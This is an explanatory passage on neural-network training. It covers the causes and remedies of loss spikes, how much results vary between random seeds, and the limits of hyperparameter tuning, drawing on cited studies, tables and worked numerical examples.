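Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues reported roughly 20 loss spikes while training PaLM, Google's 2022 language model. They responded by going back about 100 steps and skipping some of the data. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) points out that the spikes did not recur when the PaLM team replayed the same batches from different checkpoints. A batch can trigger a spike, but only if the weights or the optimiser's state have already made the run susceptible.

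Chen and colleagues trained small models at raised learning rates. They found that skipping the batches that triggered a loss spike and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only postponed the next spike by a few steps. Leaving out the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss suppressed the visible spikes but made the models learn less well.

The K2-Horizon spike counts are further evidence of this. The 3.7-billion and 36-billion models received identical batches at every step and had the same peak learning rate, yet one had 226 spikes and the other 33. The data alone can't explain the gap, but the models also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

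In the largest run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The run restarted repeatedly from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within the next few steps. After a rollback to step 196,000, the run got past this point. More spikes followed, and the run restarted over forty times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 got it through. One of the six earlier attempts didn't spike, so replays from the same checkpoint are not identical. Rolling back further probably lets the weights differ more by the time they reach the steps where the loss spiked. It doesn't remove whatever made the run susceptible, which may be why the loss spiked again later.

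### Growing attention scores

One candidate for that underlying condition is in the attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The layer computes a query vector q for one token and a key vector k for another, and their attention score is q·k/√d, where d is the number of components in each vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by taking e^score for each token and dividing by the total.

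If two tokens have attention scores of 1 and 0, they get attention weights of 73% and 27%. Doubling the length of all queries and keys quadruples the scores, and the split becomes 98% to 2%. After another doubling, the second token gets about one part in nine million. The layer then attends almost entirely to the first token, and training can hardly change this because the slope of the attention weights with respect to the scores is almost zero.

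*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) found that attention scores also grow in small models trained at high learning rates, after other researchers had seen this in large models. The scores grew because the query and key vectors became longer, not because they pointed more in the same direction. Each score multiplies a query by a key, so when both lengthen at the same rate, the score grows with the square of their length.

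Developers can normalise queries and keys, rescaling each to a fixed size. If d = 128 and the components have a root mean square of 1, each vector has length √128, and no score can exceed √128, or about 11.3. Many versions then multiply the result by learned factors called gains, which can grow and raise this limit.

*NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) describes both situations in a model for tabular data rather than text. Without normalisation, the factors that scale the attention scores grew, and then the gradient and the loss jumped. With normalisation and learned gains, the gains kept growing in one layer while the loss stayed nearly flat, and the gradient rose only later. The developers removed the gains. They note that parts of the network may benefit from attending to only a few items, so growing scores aren't always a problem.

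Another option is to cap the scores, for which *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) gives the formula cap · tanh(score/cap). With a cap of 50, a score of 10 becomes 9.9 and a score of 100 becomes 48, so small scores barely change and none can exceed 50. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) explains a third method, QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys whenever a score exceeds a threshold. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) compared QK-Clip with normalisation in a model with 400 million weights. Under QK-Clip the highest score stayed near the threshold, whereas normalisation kept it lower and produced fewer large jumps in the gradient.

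### Growing output scores and rounding error

Normalised attention doesn't prevent every spike. Chen and colleagues used it in all their runs to rule out attention scores as a cause and still reproduced spikes that came from the last layer. This layer gives every token in the vocabulary an output score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Adam can make the output scores drift upwards together. The gradients for the last layer's weights sum to zero over the vocabulary, because the predicted probabilities and the correct answer both sum to 1. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average weight unchanged. Adam divides each gradient by its own √v, where v is the running average of squared gradients, so the updates no longer cancel. For example, gradients of −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 sum to zero, but dividing them by √v values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 gives −1, 3 and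 2, which sum to 4.

In exact arithmetic this drift would be harmless, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 301 and 300 give the same probabilities, 73% and 27%, as scores of 1 and 0. But computers round numbers, and BF16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training, can represent only the even numbers between 256 and 512. It rounds 301 to 300, so the two scores become equal and each probability becomes 50%. FP32, the 32-bit format, has steps of about 0.00003 in that range, so it keeps the difference.

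Chen and colleagues varied only the precision of the last layer in models with 28 million weights, at a very high learning rate of 0.1. Runs that computed the layer in BF16 and also stored its weights and optimiser state in BF16 failed first. Runs that computed in BF16 but stored the weights in FP32 failed later, and runs entirely in FP32 stayed stable with all five seeds. The output scores grew in the stable runs too, so their growth alone wasn't enough to cause failure. In the low-precision runs, the rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

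Unlike the brief spikes in the K2 records, some rises in loss are never reversed. Two models with 404 million weights each had almost the same loss for most of training, until the loss of the one with the higher learning rate began to climb and never recovered. Chen and colleagues call this a time-bomb spike. Longer training gives the drift behind it more time to build up, while weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, delays the failure.

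The usual remedy is the PaLM team's z-loss, a penalty on output scores. It adds λ·(log Z)² to the loss, where Z is the sum of e^score over the vocabulary and λ is a small constant. If every score rises by 100, the probabilities don't change but log Z rises by 100. With λ = 0.0001, a log Z of 100 adds 1 to the loss, so training pushes the scores back down.

In the 28-million-parameter model, three changes each kept the rounding error small and prevented the failure with all five seeds: adding the z-loss, subtracting the average from the last layer's weights after each step, and training that layer with SGD and momentum instead of Adam. At the highest learning rate for the 404-million-parameter model, only SGD with momentum remained stable. These results are strong evidence that rounding can cause a failure, but Chen and colleagues warn that results from such high learning rates may not carry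 over to large models in normal training. They also cite other work in which rounding inside the attention calculation caused late instability, so a precise last layer may not be enough.

### When Adam's running average lags behind

Adam can also cause loss spikes without rounding errors. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, demonstrated this on the loss x²/2, whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Gradient descent converges on it at any learning rate below 2. With Adam at much lower rates, the loss fell steadily for a while and then jumped.

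As x approaches the minimum, the slope of the loss shrinks, and so does v. Dividing by a smaller √v makes Adam's steps longer relative to the slope. Each spike began when η/√v reached about 38, the stability threshold for Adam's usual momentum setting. The swings then grow, but v starts rising only once the squared slope exceeds it. If √v is 0.01 and the slope has fallen to 0.001, the slope can grow tenfold while v is still falling. Once v has risen enough, the steps shorten and the loss comes back down. According to Bai and colleagues, briefly exceeding the threshold causes only the small oscillations of the edge of stability, and a spike occurs only when η/√v stays above it.

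The same lag appears when a large gradient suddenly follows a period of small ones. Bai and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Igor Molybog and others, who found that gradients in a network's early layers can shrink almost to zero and then spike.

The setting β₂, the fraction of v that Adam keeps at each step, determines how long the lag lasts. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, a slope that jumps from almost zero to a constant value makes Adam's steps grow to about 6.6 times their normal length before v catches up. With β₂ = 0.95, they peak at about 1.1 times. Bai and colleagues found that lowering β₂ reduced spikes, but all the K2-Horizon models used 0.95 and still spiked.

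Gradient clipping addresses the sudden gradient rather than the lag. It shortens any gradient longer than a set limit to that limit, so one extreme batch has less influence. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the limit was 1.0, and clipping took effect on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second. Spikes still occurred, so clipping isn't sufficient to prevent them all, but we can't tell how many it prevented without a matching run that didn't use it. Clipping gives only limited protection under Adam, because the length of a step depends on how the current gradient compares with past ones. In a layer whose gradients are usually around 0.001, a gradient clipped to 1 is still a thousand times larger than normal.

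Gradient size isn't much use as an early warning either. In the same model, an unusually large gradient raised the odds of a spike only within the next ten steps, and the spike may already have begun when the large gradient appeared.

### Whether spikes harm the finished model

The K2-V2 developers rolled back wide spikes partly because they had seen such spikes sometimes hurt the model's later performance on tasks. Evidence on narrow spikes is weaker. In the final training history of the 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, 403 spikes remain, and its developers report that it beats open models of similar size on most benchmarks. Severe lasting damage is therefore unlikely, but there is no copy of the model trained without spikes for comparison.

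The deepest rollback of the largest model discarded 4,217 training steps, or about 141 billion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 22,124 steps in its deepest rollback, 2% of its run.

A model's performance can drop even when its loss curve is smooth. During the 3.7-billion-parameter model's next training stage, its score fell by about 28 percentage points on a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning and by about 15 on one of school mathematics, without any spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next evaluation.

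Researchers still disagree about which mechanism causes spikes in the largest runs. Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 that regions of lower loss are also more sharply curved, so training becomes unstable as the loss falls. Bai and colleagues object that the loss can spike under Adam even when the curvature is constant. Their example proves that a spike doesn't require rising curvature, but rising curvature may still contribute in a real network. Farid lists as an open question whether spikes in large runs throw the weights out of a sharp valley into a flatter one, cross a stability threshold, or carry the weights out of the region around one minimum.

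Researchers could test these explanations directly by resuming training many times from a checkpoint such as the one at step 199,500, from which most replays spiked. In each set of replays they could change one thing, such as the precision of the last layer, β₂ or a cap on the attention scores. If the spikes stopped only when they changed β₂, that would favour Adam's lag over the other explanations for that spike.

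## What changes when only the random seed changes

Two runs with the same code, data and hyperparameters can end differently if their random seeds differ. The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the examples, and choices such as how the program crops or flips images.

If everything else in the program is deterministic, a fixed seed makes a run exactly repeatable. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) presents a robot simulator without the variable message delays that usually make such runs irreproducible. The paper uses it to train a drone to hover with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Five runs with one seed ended with identical weights and a score of 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, or 7% of the mean. Repeating a run with one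 seed therefore doesn't show how much the result would vary with other seeds.

### Weights, function and score

Runs can differ in their weights, in the function they compute and in their score on a test. A difference in weights doesn't imply a difference in the function, because the hidden units of a layer have no natural order. In the seven-weight example, swapping the two hidden units together with their output weights turns

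3·ReLU(x + 2) − 3·ReLU(−x − 2)

into

−3·ReLU(−x − 2) + 3·ReLU(x + 2)

Six of the seven weights have changed, but the output is the same for every x. The units in a layer of 20 can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and the network computes the same function with any of them.

Two classifiers with the same test score can still compute different functions. If each gets 90 of 100 test questions right but they miss different ones, they could disagree on as many as 20.

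The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor measure of how different two runs are. Researchers often use the loss barrier instead. They blend the two networks' weights, w and w′, in every proportion α between 0 and 1 and look for the largest value of

L(αw + (1 − α)w′) − αL(w) − (1 − α)L(w′)

The loss barrier between two networks is the largest amount by which the loss of a blend of their weights exceeds the corresponding weighted average of their own losses. If the barrier is zero, people usually consider both networks to be in the same basin, a connected region of low loss, and averaging their weights gives a network that also works. A positive barrier means the loss rises somewhere between them.

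Reordering a network's units can create a barrier by itself. Suppose the only training example is x = 2 with desired output 12, which both versions of the seven-weight network fit exactly. Halfway between them, each weight is the average of a number and its negative, so every weight is zero. The blended network outputs 0 and has a loss of 144, so the barrier is 144 even though the two original networks compute the same function. One should therefore try to match the order of the two networks' units before interpreting a barrier.

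### Changing one weight and training again

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how small a difference is enough to separate two runs. Earlier experiments had copied a partly trained network and given each copy its own random order of examples, so the copies kept receiving different data until the end. Kwok and colleagues made a single change instead:

1. They trained a network from a random start up to some chosen step.
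2. They copied it and added a small perturbation to the weights of one copy.
3. They trained both copies to the end with the same batches in the same order, the same random changes to the images, and deterministic arithmetic.
4. They measured the loss barrier between the two finished networks, along with other differences.

They also checked that two copies without a perturbation end up exactly identical, so any difference at the end must come from the perturbation.

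Their main network was a small residual network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with about 89% accuracy. Perturbing the starting weights by 0.01% of their size reliably produced a large barrier. They then made changes of the same relative size to fewer and fewer weights, and changing one weight in about a million was still enough. Such a change is well below the random rounding differences that ordinary hardware introduces, so two runs with the same seed can also separate on that hardware.

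Training quickly becomes less sensitive to these perturbations. When Kwok and colleagues applied the same perturbations after about 125 of 25,000 steps, the barriers were much smaller. Halfway through training, only very large perturbations, about 10% of the size of the starting weights, produced any barrier.

To test whether the separated networks were just reordered versions of each other, the researchers searched for the order of units that brought the two sets of weights closest together. Reordering didn't lower the barriers. They think a better search is unlikely to find an order that does, because their search does lower barriers between networks that started from unrelated weights.

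Averaging the outputs of the two copies gave more direct evidence that their functions differ. The average was more accurate the more their internal representations differed, and averaging two identical functions can't improve accuracy. Fine-tuned vision transformers didn't show this pattern. In this experiment, a tiny early change altered the weights and the function, but test accuracies stayed between 88% and 90% across all the CIFAR-10 settings.

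A longer warm-up made runs less likely to separate, as did a wider and shallower network, while Adam made separation worse. Even together, the longer warm-up and the wider network didn't remove the barriers that arose from perturbing the starting weights. The main text and appendix of *The Butterfly Effect* contradict each other on batch size and weight decay, so the evidence on both is unclear.

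### Pre-trained networks

Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on a new task. Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks are orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. They pre-trained a larger residual network on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of photographs, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. After full pre-training, perturbations of up to 1% led to barriers of 0.00 between the finished copies, so the two networks were still in the same basin even though they were about 40 units apart in weight space.

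But more pre-training doesn't always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two tasks that require drawing inferences from text, the checkpoint with the most pre-training had the largest barriers. When they fine-tuned OLMo, a newer language model with a billion weights, on mathematics problems, it was also less stable after longer pre-training. They suspect that long pre-training can fit a model too closely to its original data and make it brittle, but they didn't test this.

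### Why this is not textbook chaos

In a textbook chaotic system, a small gap between two paths grows like e^(λt), where t is time and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. While the gap is small, it stays proportional to its initial size, so a starting gap a thousand times larger leads to a later gap a thousand times larger.

Kwok and colleagues found neither pattern. The distance between the copies grew during training, but neither it nor the barrier grew exponentially. The initial size of the perturbation hardly mattered. In the fine-tuning experiment on photographs, perturbations of 0.001% and 1% led to final distances of 39.4 and 40.4. Nobody has yet explained this pattern of growth.

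Stein and Raidl argue that exponential growth is too narrow a test for sensitivity. A Lyapunov exponent describes the average growth of infinitely small gaps over infinite time, but a training run starts with a finite gap and lasts a finite number of steps. They call a system sensitive if small initial changes may eventually lead to significantly different behaviour, and neural network training meets that definition.

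### Equal test scores and different behaviour

Two runs that get the same test score may compute different functions, and the difference matters once the networks receive inputs unlike those in the test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training recipe underspecified when it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Such networks can behave very differently in use, and the paper gives examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, genomics and the prediction of clinical risk from health records.

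Underspecification differs from a mismatch between the training data and the real task. If the data reward the wrong behaviour, every seed is likely to produce a poor network. An underspecified training procedure may produce a good network with one seed and a poor one with another, even though both score about the same on the usual test.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, gave an early and extreme example. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. All 100 runs began from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of the final classification layer and the order of the examples.

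The runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

A network that only checks whether both sentences contain the same words will get every such pair wrong. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the runs that failed used a strategy close to this, while the better ones used the grammar of the sentences. The paper also cites a finding by Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues that these two groups lie in separate basins. The order of the examples and the starting weights of one layer therefore led the runs to different basins, which corresponded to different ways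 of solving the task.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that a network with few built-in biases is equally likely to reach. Reducing the variation may therefore require architectures that favour some solutions over others. More training on the same kind of sentence pairs might not help, since the word-matching strategy produces almost no loss on them.

### How much language-model scores vary

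Part of the spread in test scores comes from which questions the test happens to include. Suppose two runs are equally good on average but disagree on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On each disputed question, one run is right and the other is wrong, so chance alone typically makes their scores differ by about 10 questions, or one percentage point. On another set of 1,000 questions, the run that scored lower might score higher.

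*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separated this chance effect from real differences between runs. The study fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise whether two sentences are paraphrases:

| Model | Standard deviation of test error | Estimated part from real differences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

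For the smaller model, the test set's limited size accounted for about 93% of the variance between seeds, so the top 15% of seeds on the validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test data. For the larger model, most of the variance arose because some seeds produced worse networks than others.

Newer studies have repeated pre-training itself with several seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds, and found that benchmark accuracy varied greatly. It still varied substantially when only the starting weights changed and the data order was fixed. Accuracy was relatively stable on HellaSwag, a benchmark that tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text.

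*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found much less variation in an average over many tasks. The study tested whether training a model on artificial bracket sequences before text improves it. Without the brackets, models trained with three different seeds averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and adding the brackets raised these scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so with only one seed the researchers could have concluded that the brackets help with grammar or that they hurt.

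These results are compatible. Averaging over many tasks cancels much of the variation in individual ones, so a stable average doesn't mean that each ability is stable.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models trained with different seeds disagree about next-token probabilities. At first, all the models gave nearly uniform probabilities. Their predictions then quickly became more alike and quickly separated again. Later in training, the larger models' predictions slowly moved back together, faster for larger models, but the smaller models' predictions never did. The models agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent words and on function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words. Scale may therefore reduce the effect of the seed on predictions, at least for common words.

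Some features of a trained network stay nearly the same when the seed changes. *Logic Before Language* (2026) measured which layers within a language model resemble each other and found almost the same pattern across three seeds, with correlations above 0.99. But two networks can share this pattern and still give different answers. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work showing that trained language models can retain a detectable fingerprint of their seed.

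### Reinforcement learning varies more

In supervised learning, every run trains on the same examples, though possibly in a different order. In reinforcement learning, the policy's actions determine which data the agent collects. If a run never happens to reach the states that give a reward, the agent can't learn how valuable they are. Small early differences can therefore have much larger effects.

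Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the spread with 100 seeds on each of 59 simulated control tasks, such as making a figure walk or swinging up a pendulum. They ran PPO for 10 million steps and SAC (soft actor-critic), which reuses old experience and encourages varied actions, for 1 million. They scored each run by its average return over every episode of the run.

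Their measure of spread is

(95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

On most of the tasks, scores can range from 0 to 1,000. If the 5th percentile is 200 and the 95th is 900, the spread is 70% of that range. The measure leaves out the best and worst 5% of runs, so a single extreme result barely affects it. Where Tanaka and Mahmood couldn't calculate a task's limits, they used the lowest and highest returns they had observed.

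On the pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of the PPO runs failed, scoring close to zero, while the others learned it. The runs differed only in their random seed.

Tanaka and Mahmood then compared PPO and SAC on 48 of the tasks with TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, which learn a model of the environment and use it to plan a few steps ahead. In the table, a method counts as failing a task if even its 95th-percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000. The spread is an average over the 21 tasks that no method failed, because runs that all fail have similar scores and would make a method look reliable.

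| Method | Steps per run | Average median score | Average spread | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 28.9% | 29.3% | 26 |
| SAC | 1 million | 26.4% | 19.9% | 24 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 39.8% | 12.0% | 17 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 40.7% | 18.2% | 19 |

For comparison, they trained supervised networks to recognise digits, classify CIFAR-10 photographs and detect objects, with 100 runs of each. The spread was at most 5%, and no run collapsed. Even TD-MPC, the most consistent of the reinforcement learning methods, varied more than twice as much.

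The 5% applies to test data of the same kind as the training data. McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs were also consistent on such data, since their MNLI scores differed by only 1.2 points. But their scores on sentences with the subject and object swapped differed by 66 points, so supervised learning isn't reliably consistent on other kinds of input.

### What narrowed the spread

Tanaka and Mahmood tested two forms of normalisation in both the policy network and the value network. Layer normalisation rescales the values within each layer, separately for every input. The other scales the output of the last hidden layer to a fixed length. Each form reduced PPO's spread or improved its overall performance, and combining them worked best. For SAC, the spread mostly stayed the same or grew. Tanaka and Mahmood kept the original hyperparameters throughout, so SAC might benefit from normalisation with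 other settings.

They also checked the median score, because a change that made every run fail would reduce the spread as well.

Improving a method's average score can leave most of the variation between seeds in place. On five Atari games, the game-playing method DQN (deep Q-network) had an average median score of 23.2%, while Rainbow, an improved version, had 56.7%. Rainbow's runs near the bottom of its range outperformed DQN's runs near the top. But the average spread fell only from 17.4% for DQN to 14.3% for Rainbow.

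### Why a mean can hide failed runs

Many papers report only the mean score and its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. Suppose that 70% of the runs of some recipe score 800 and the other 30% score 0. If the runs happen to split in exactly these proportions, the usual summaries look like this:

| Summary | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
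| Mean ± standard error | 560 ± 122 | 560 ± 37 |
| Mean ± standard deviation | 560 ± 386 | 560 ± 368 |
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 0, 800, 800 | 0, 800, 800 |

No run scores anywhere near 560, although a reader who sees "560 ± 37" would probably expect most runs to score around that. The standard error measures how precisely we know the mean, so it shrinks as we add runs, while the share of failures stays at 30%.

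The standard deviation doesn't shrink in this way, but it can also mislead. With 100 runs, the band of one standard deviation around the mean goes from 192 to 928. It leaves out every failed run and extends above the best score. Tanaka and Mahmood found that the band also missed the group of failures in real PPO scores on the pendulum task. Across their PPO and SAC experiments, only about 32% of the sets of scores were compatible with the bell-shaped normal distribution, which the standard deviation summarizes well.

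They recommend plotting the learning curve of every run and highlighting the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If some runs succeed and others fail, averaging them at each step produces a curve that matches none of them. The choice of the middle 90% has no theoretical basis, however, and with only five runs, the 5th percentile is close to the worst result.

The standard error is still the right way to judge whether one recipe is better than another on average. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) trained a language model with 170 million weights using ten seeds and found that a new training method gave a statistically significant average gain of 0.41 points. A single pair of runs could easily have failed to show this gain, because changing the seed alone can move a score by about as much.

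Testing only a few seeds can also miss failures, especially rare ones. If 30% of runs fail, three seeds will all succeed 34% of the time, five seeds 17% of the time and ten seeds about 3% of the time. If one run in 20 fails, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 59 seeds. Training a large language model even ten times is usually too expensive, so the variation between seeds at that scale is mostly unknown.

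People can also train several networks and keep the best one. This works for the pendulum, because a failed run has an obviously low score. It would not have worked for the BERT runs, because their MNLI scores were nearly identical. To choose between those runs, you need test sentences on which word-matching gives the wrong answer, so you have to suspect in advance that some networks are matching words.

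## What hyperparameter tuning can and cannot secure

Hyperparameter tuning means training with many settings, each a combination of learning rate, batch size and so on, and keeping the one that scores best. It selects a setting to train with, whereas training ten seeds and keeping the best network selects a finished run. Tuning can fix a setup that diverges, since changing the learning rate alone can be enough to make it train. It is harder to know how good the chosen setting really is, and whether it will work on another task or in a larger network.

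### Two kinds of sensitivity

A method can be sensitive to its hyperparameters in two ways. Its score may vary a lot between settings on a single task. Or each task may need a different setting, so that using one setting for all of them loses much of the performance.

A sensitivity curve plots the average score against the value of one hyperparameter. The curve has to cover a wide range of values because a narrow range can miss the best one, as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates.

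For the second kind, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact definition. They first rescale the scores on each task so that the 5th percentile of everything they observed becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. Then

sensitivity = (average over tasks of the best score on each task) − (best average score of any single setting)

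Here are two invented methods with three settings each:

| Setting | Method 1, task X | Method 1, task Y | Method 2, task X | Method 2, task Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With separate tuning for each task, method 1 averages 0.95. Its best single setting, B, averages 0.75, so its sensitivity is 0.20. Method 2's performance varies more between settings on each task, but setting A is best on both, so the method has zero sensitivity and needs careful tuning only once.

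Whether one hyperparameter setting seems to suit every task depends on which tasks one tests. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of DQN, whose score hardly depends on the setting in three classic control tasks. Testing only those three would suggest that one setting works for every task, but a fourth task, landing a simulated spacecraft, makes this very unlikely.

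Adkins and colleagues applied their definition of sensitivity to PPO on five simulated robots, comparing the plain method with six variants that normalise some quantity during training. Three of these rescale the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average. All three raised the score with per-task tuning, but they also raised sensitivity, and for two of them sensitivity rose by more than the score. None of the six clearly raised the score while lowering sensitivity. Some published improvements may therefore come partly from methods that benefit more from tuning.

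These figures leave out most of the risk of divergence. Adkins and colleagues dropped every setting that diverged in more than 10% of its runs, and averaged each remaining setting's results over only the runs that didn't diverge.

### Grid, random and model-based search

Grid search picks a few values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination. Adkins and colleagues used five values for each of four hyperparameters, which gives 5⁴ = 625 settings. Testing each setting with 200 seeds on each of five robots took 625,000 runs for each version of PPO, and over 4.3 million in all. They also count 25 hyperparameters in Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, so trying just two values for each would give more than 33 million settings.

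If hyperparameters acted independently, one could tune them one at a time, and 20 trials would replace the grid of 625. They often interact, however. Suppose a task gives these scores:

| | Small batch | Large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 70 | 60 |
| High learning rate | 0 | 90 |

The high learning rate diverges with small batches, as in the earlier calculation of stable rates. From a score of 70, changing only the learning rate or only the batch size lowers the score, so tuning one hyperparameter at a time stops there. Reaching 90 requires changing both together.

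Random search draws each setting at random from chosen ranges. With 59 draws, the chance that at least one falls in the best 5% of the search space is 95%, however many hyperparameters there are. Random search also tries more values of each hyperparameter than a grid search with the same number of trials. For example, 25 random draws test 25 learning rates, while a 5 × 5 grid tests five. But settings in the best 5% may still perform poorly. If only one setting in a thousand trains well, a 95% chance of finding one takes about 3,000 draws.

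Model-based search uses the results so far to decide what to try next. Bayesian optimisation fits a model that predicts the score from the setting, then tries a setting whose predicted score is good or very uncertain. The Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE) instead models where the better and worse settings lie, and favours values that are more common among the better ones. These methods usually need fewer trials, but early results can steer them towards poor settings, and they can't find a good setting outside the ranges they search.

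### Why the best of many runs looks too good

Suppose that every setting is equally good, with a true average score of 500, and that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 50. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best result will on average look like this:

| Settings tried | Best score with 1 seed each | Best average with 25 seeds each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 577 | 515 |
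| 100 | 625 | 525 |
| 1,000 | 662 | 532 |

The best of 100 settings appears to score 125 points above its true score, even though tuning has improved nothing here. This also distorts comparisons between methods. If a team tries 100 settings for its new method and 10 for the method it compares against, the new method scores 48 points higher on average even when the two are identical.

Noise can also make the search pick a worse setting. Suppose one setting always scores 600 and twenty others each average 500 with a standard deviation of 100. With one run each, the chance that at least one of the twenty beats 600 is 97%. The search then keeps a setting that is 100 points worse on average.

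Retraining the chosen setting with seeds that weren't used to choose it corrects the inflated score. The winner of 100 settings then averages 500 again. If the original run is averaged with nine new ones, its lucky score of 625 still raises the average to 512.5. In supervised learning, a separate test set provides fresh evidence about the choice, but in reinforcement learning people often tune and test in the same simulator, so that evidence has to come from new seeds. Retraining with new seeds corrects the estimate but can't recover a better setting that the search rejected.

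In supervised learning, part of the noise in validation scores comes from which examples are in the validation set. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this noise leads to a worse choice. At each point in a search, the leader is the setting with the best validation score so far. They define overtuning as the current leader's test error minus the lowest test error of any leader up to then. If successive leaders had test errors of 20%, 15% and 17%, the overtuning would be 2 percentage points, and the search would have lost 40% of the 5 points it had gained.

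Schneider and colleagues calculated this for seven published collections of tuning experiments, leaving out searches that barely improved on the first setting. About 60% of the remaining searches had no overtuning. In about 10%, the final choice was worse on test data than the first setting tried. They found that more data made overtuning rarer and milder, as did repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many different splits of the data. In a separate comparison, Bayesian optimisation overtuned slightly more often than random search but lost less when it did.

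### What 160,000 runs found

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of tuning in policy learning. The researchers trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. Half of the datasets came from Atari games and half from continuous control, where the policy outputs quantities such as the forces on a robot's joints. All the algorithms learned from recorded behaviour, without trying out actions themselves. Five ran on both kinds of task and five only on continuous control. For most pairs of algorithm and dataset, the researchers tried about 200 hyperparameter settings, chosen by random search and the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE).

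They measured the influence of each hyperparameter by Spearman's rank correlation between its value and the score, which is 1 if the score always rises as the value increases and −1 if it always falls. They ignored the sign and divided each correlation by the sum for all hyperparameters, so each got a share of the total. This measure can miss important effects. If five increasing learning rates score 0, 50, 100, 50 and 0, the correlation is zero, although the learning rate strongly affects the score. Because the measure covers one hyperparameter at a time, it can also miss interactions.

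In Atari, the learning rate had the largest share for all five algorithms. For one of them, CQL, its median share was 56%. Continuous control gave a more varied picture:

| Algorithm | How it learns | Most influential hyperparameter |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | Imitates short sequences of actions | Learning rate |
| VQ-BeT | Imitates actions through a learned code | Learning rate |
| Diffusion Policy | Produces actions by removing noise in steps | Number of noise steps |
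| Decision Transformer | Predicts actions that lead to a requested reward | Number of hidden units |
| BCQ | Learns values, considers only actions like those in the data | Discount factor |
| CQL | Learns deliberately cautious values | Threshold that controls the caution |
| ReBRAC | Learns values, penalises leaving the data | Strength of the penalty on the policy |

Unlike most hyperparameters, the discount factor γ changes which value function is correct. In the two-state example at the start, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.4 changed the best action from moving to staying. A search over γ may therefore pick a setting because it makes learning easier, even though the network then learns the values for a different objective.

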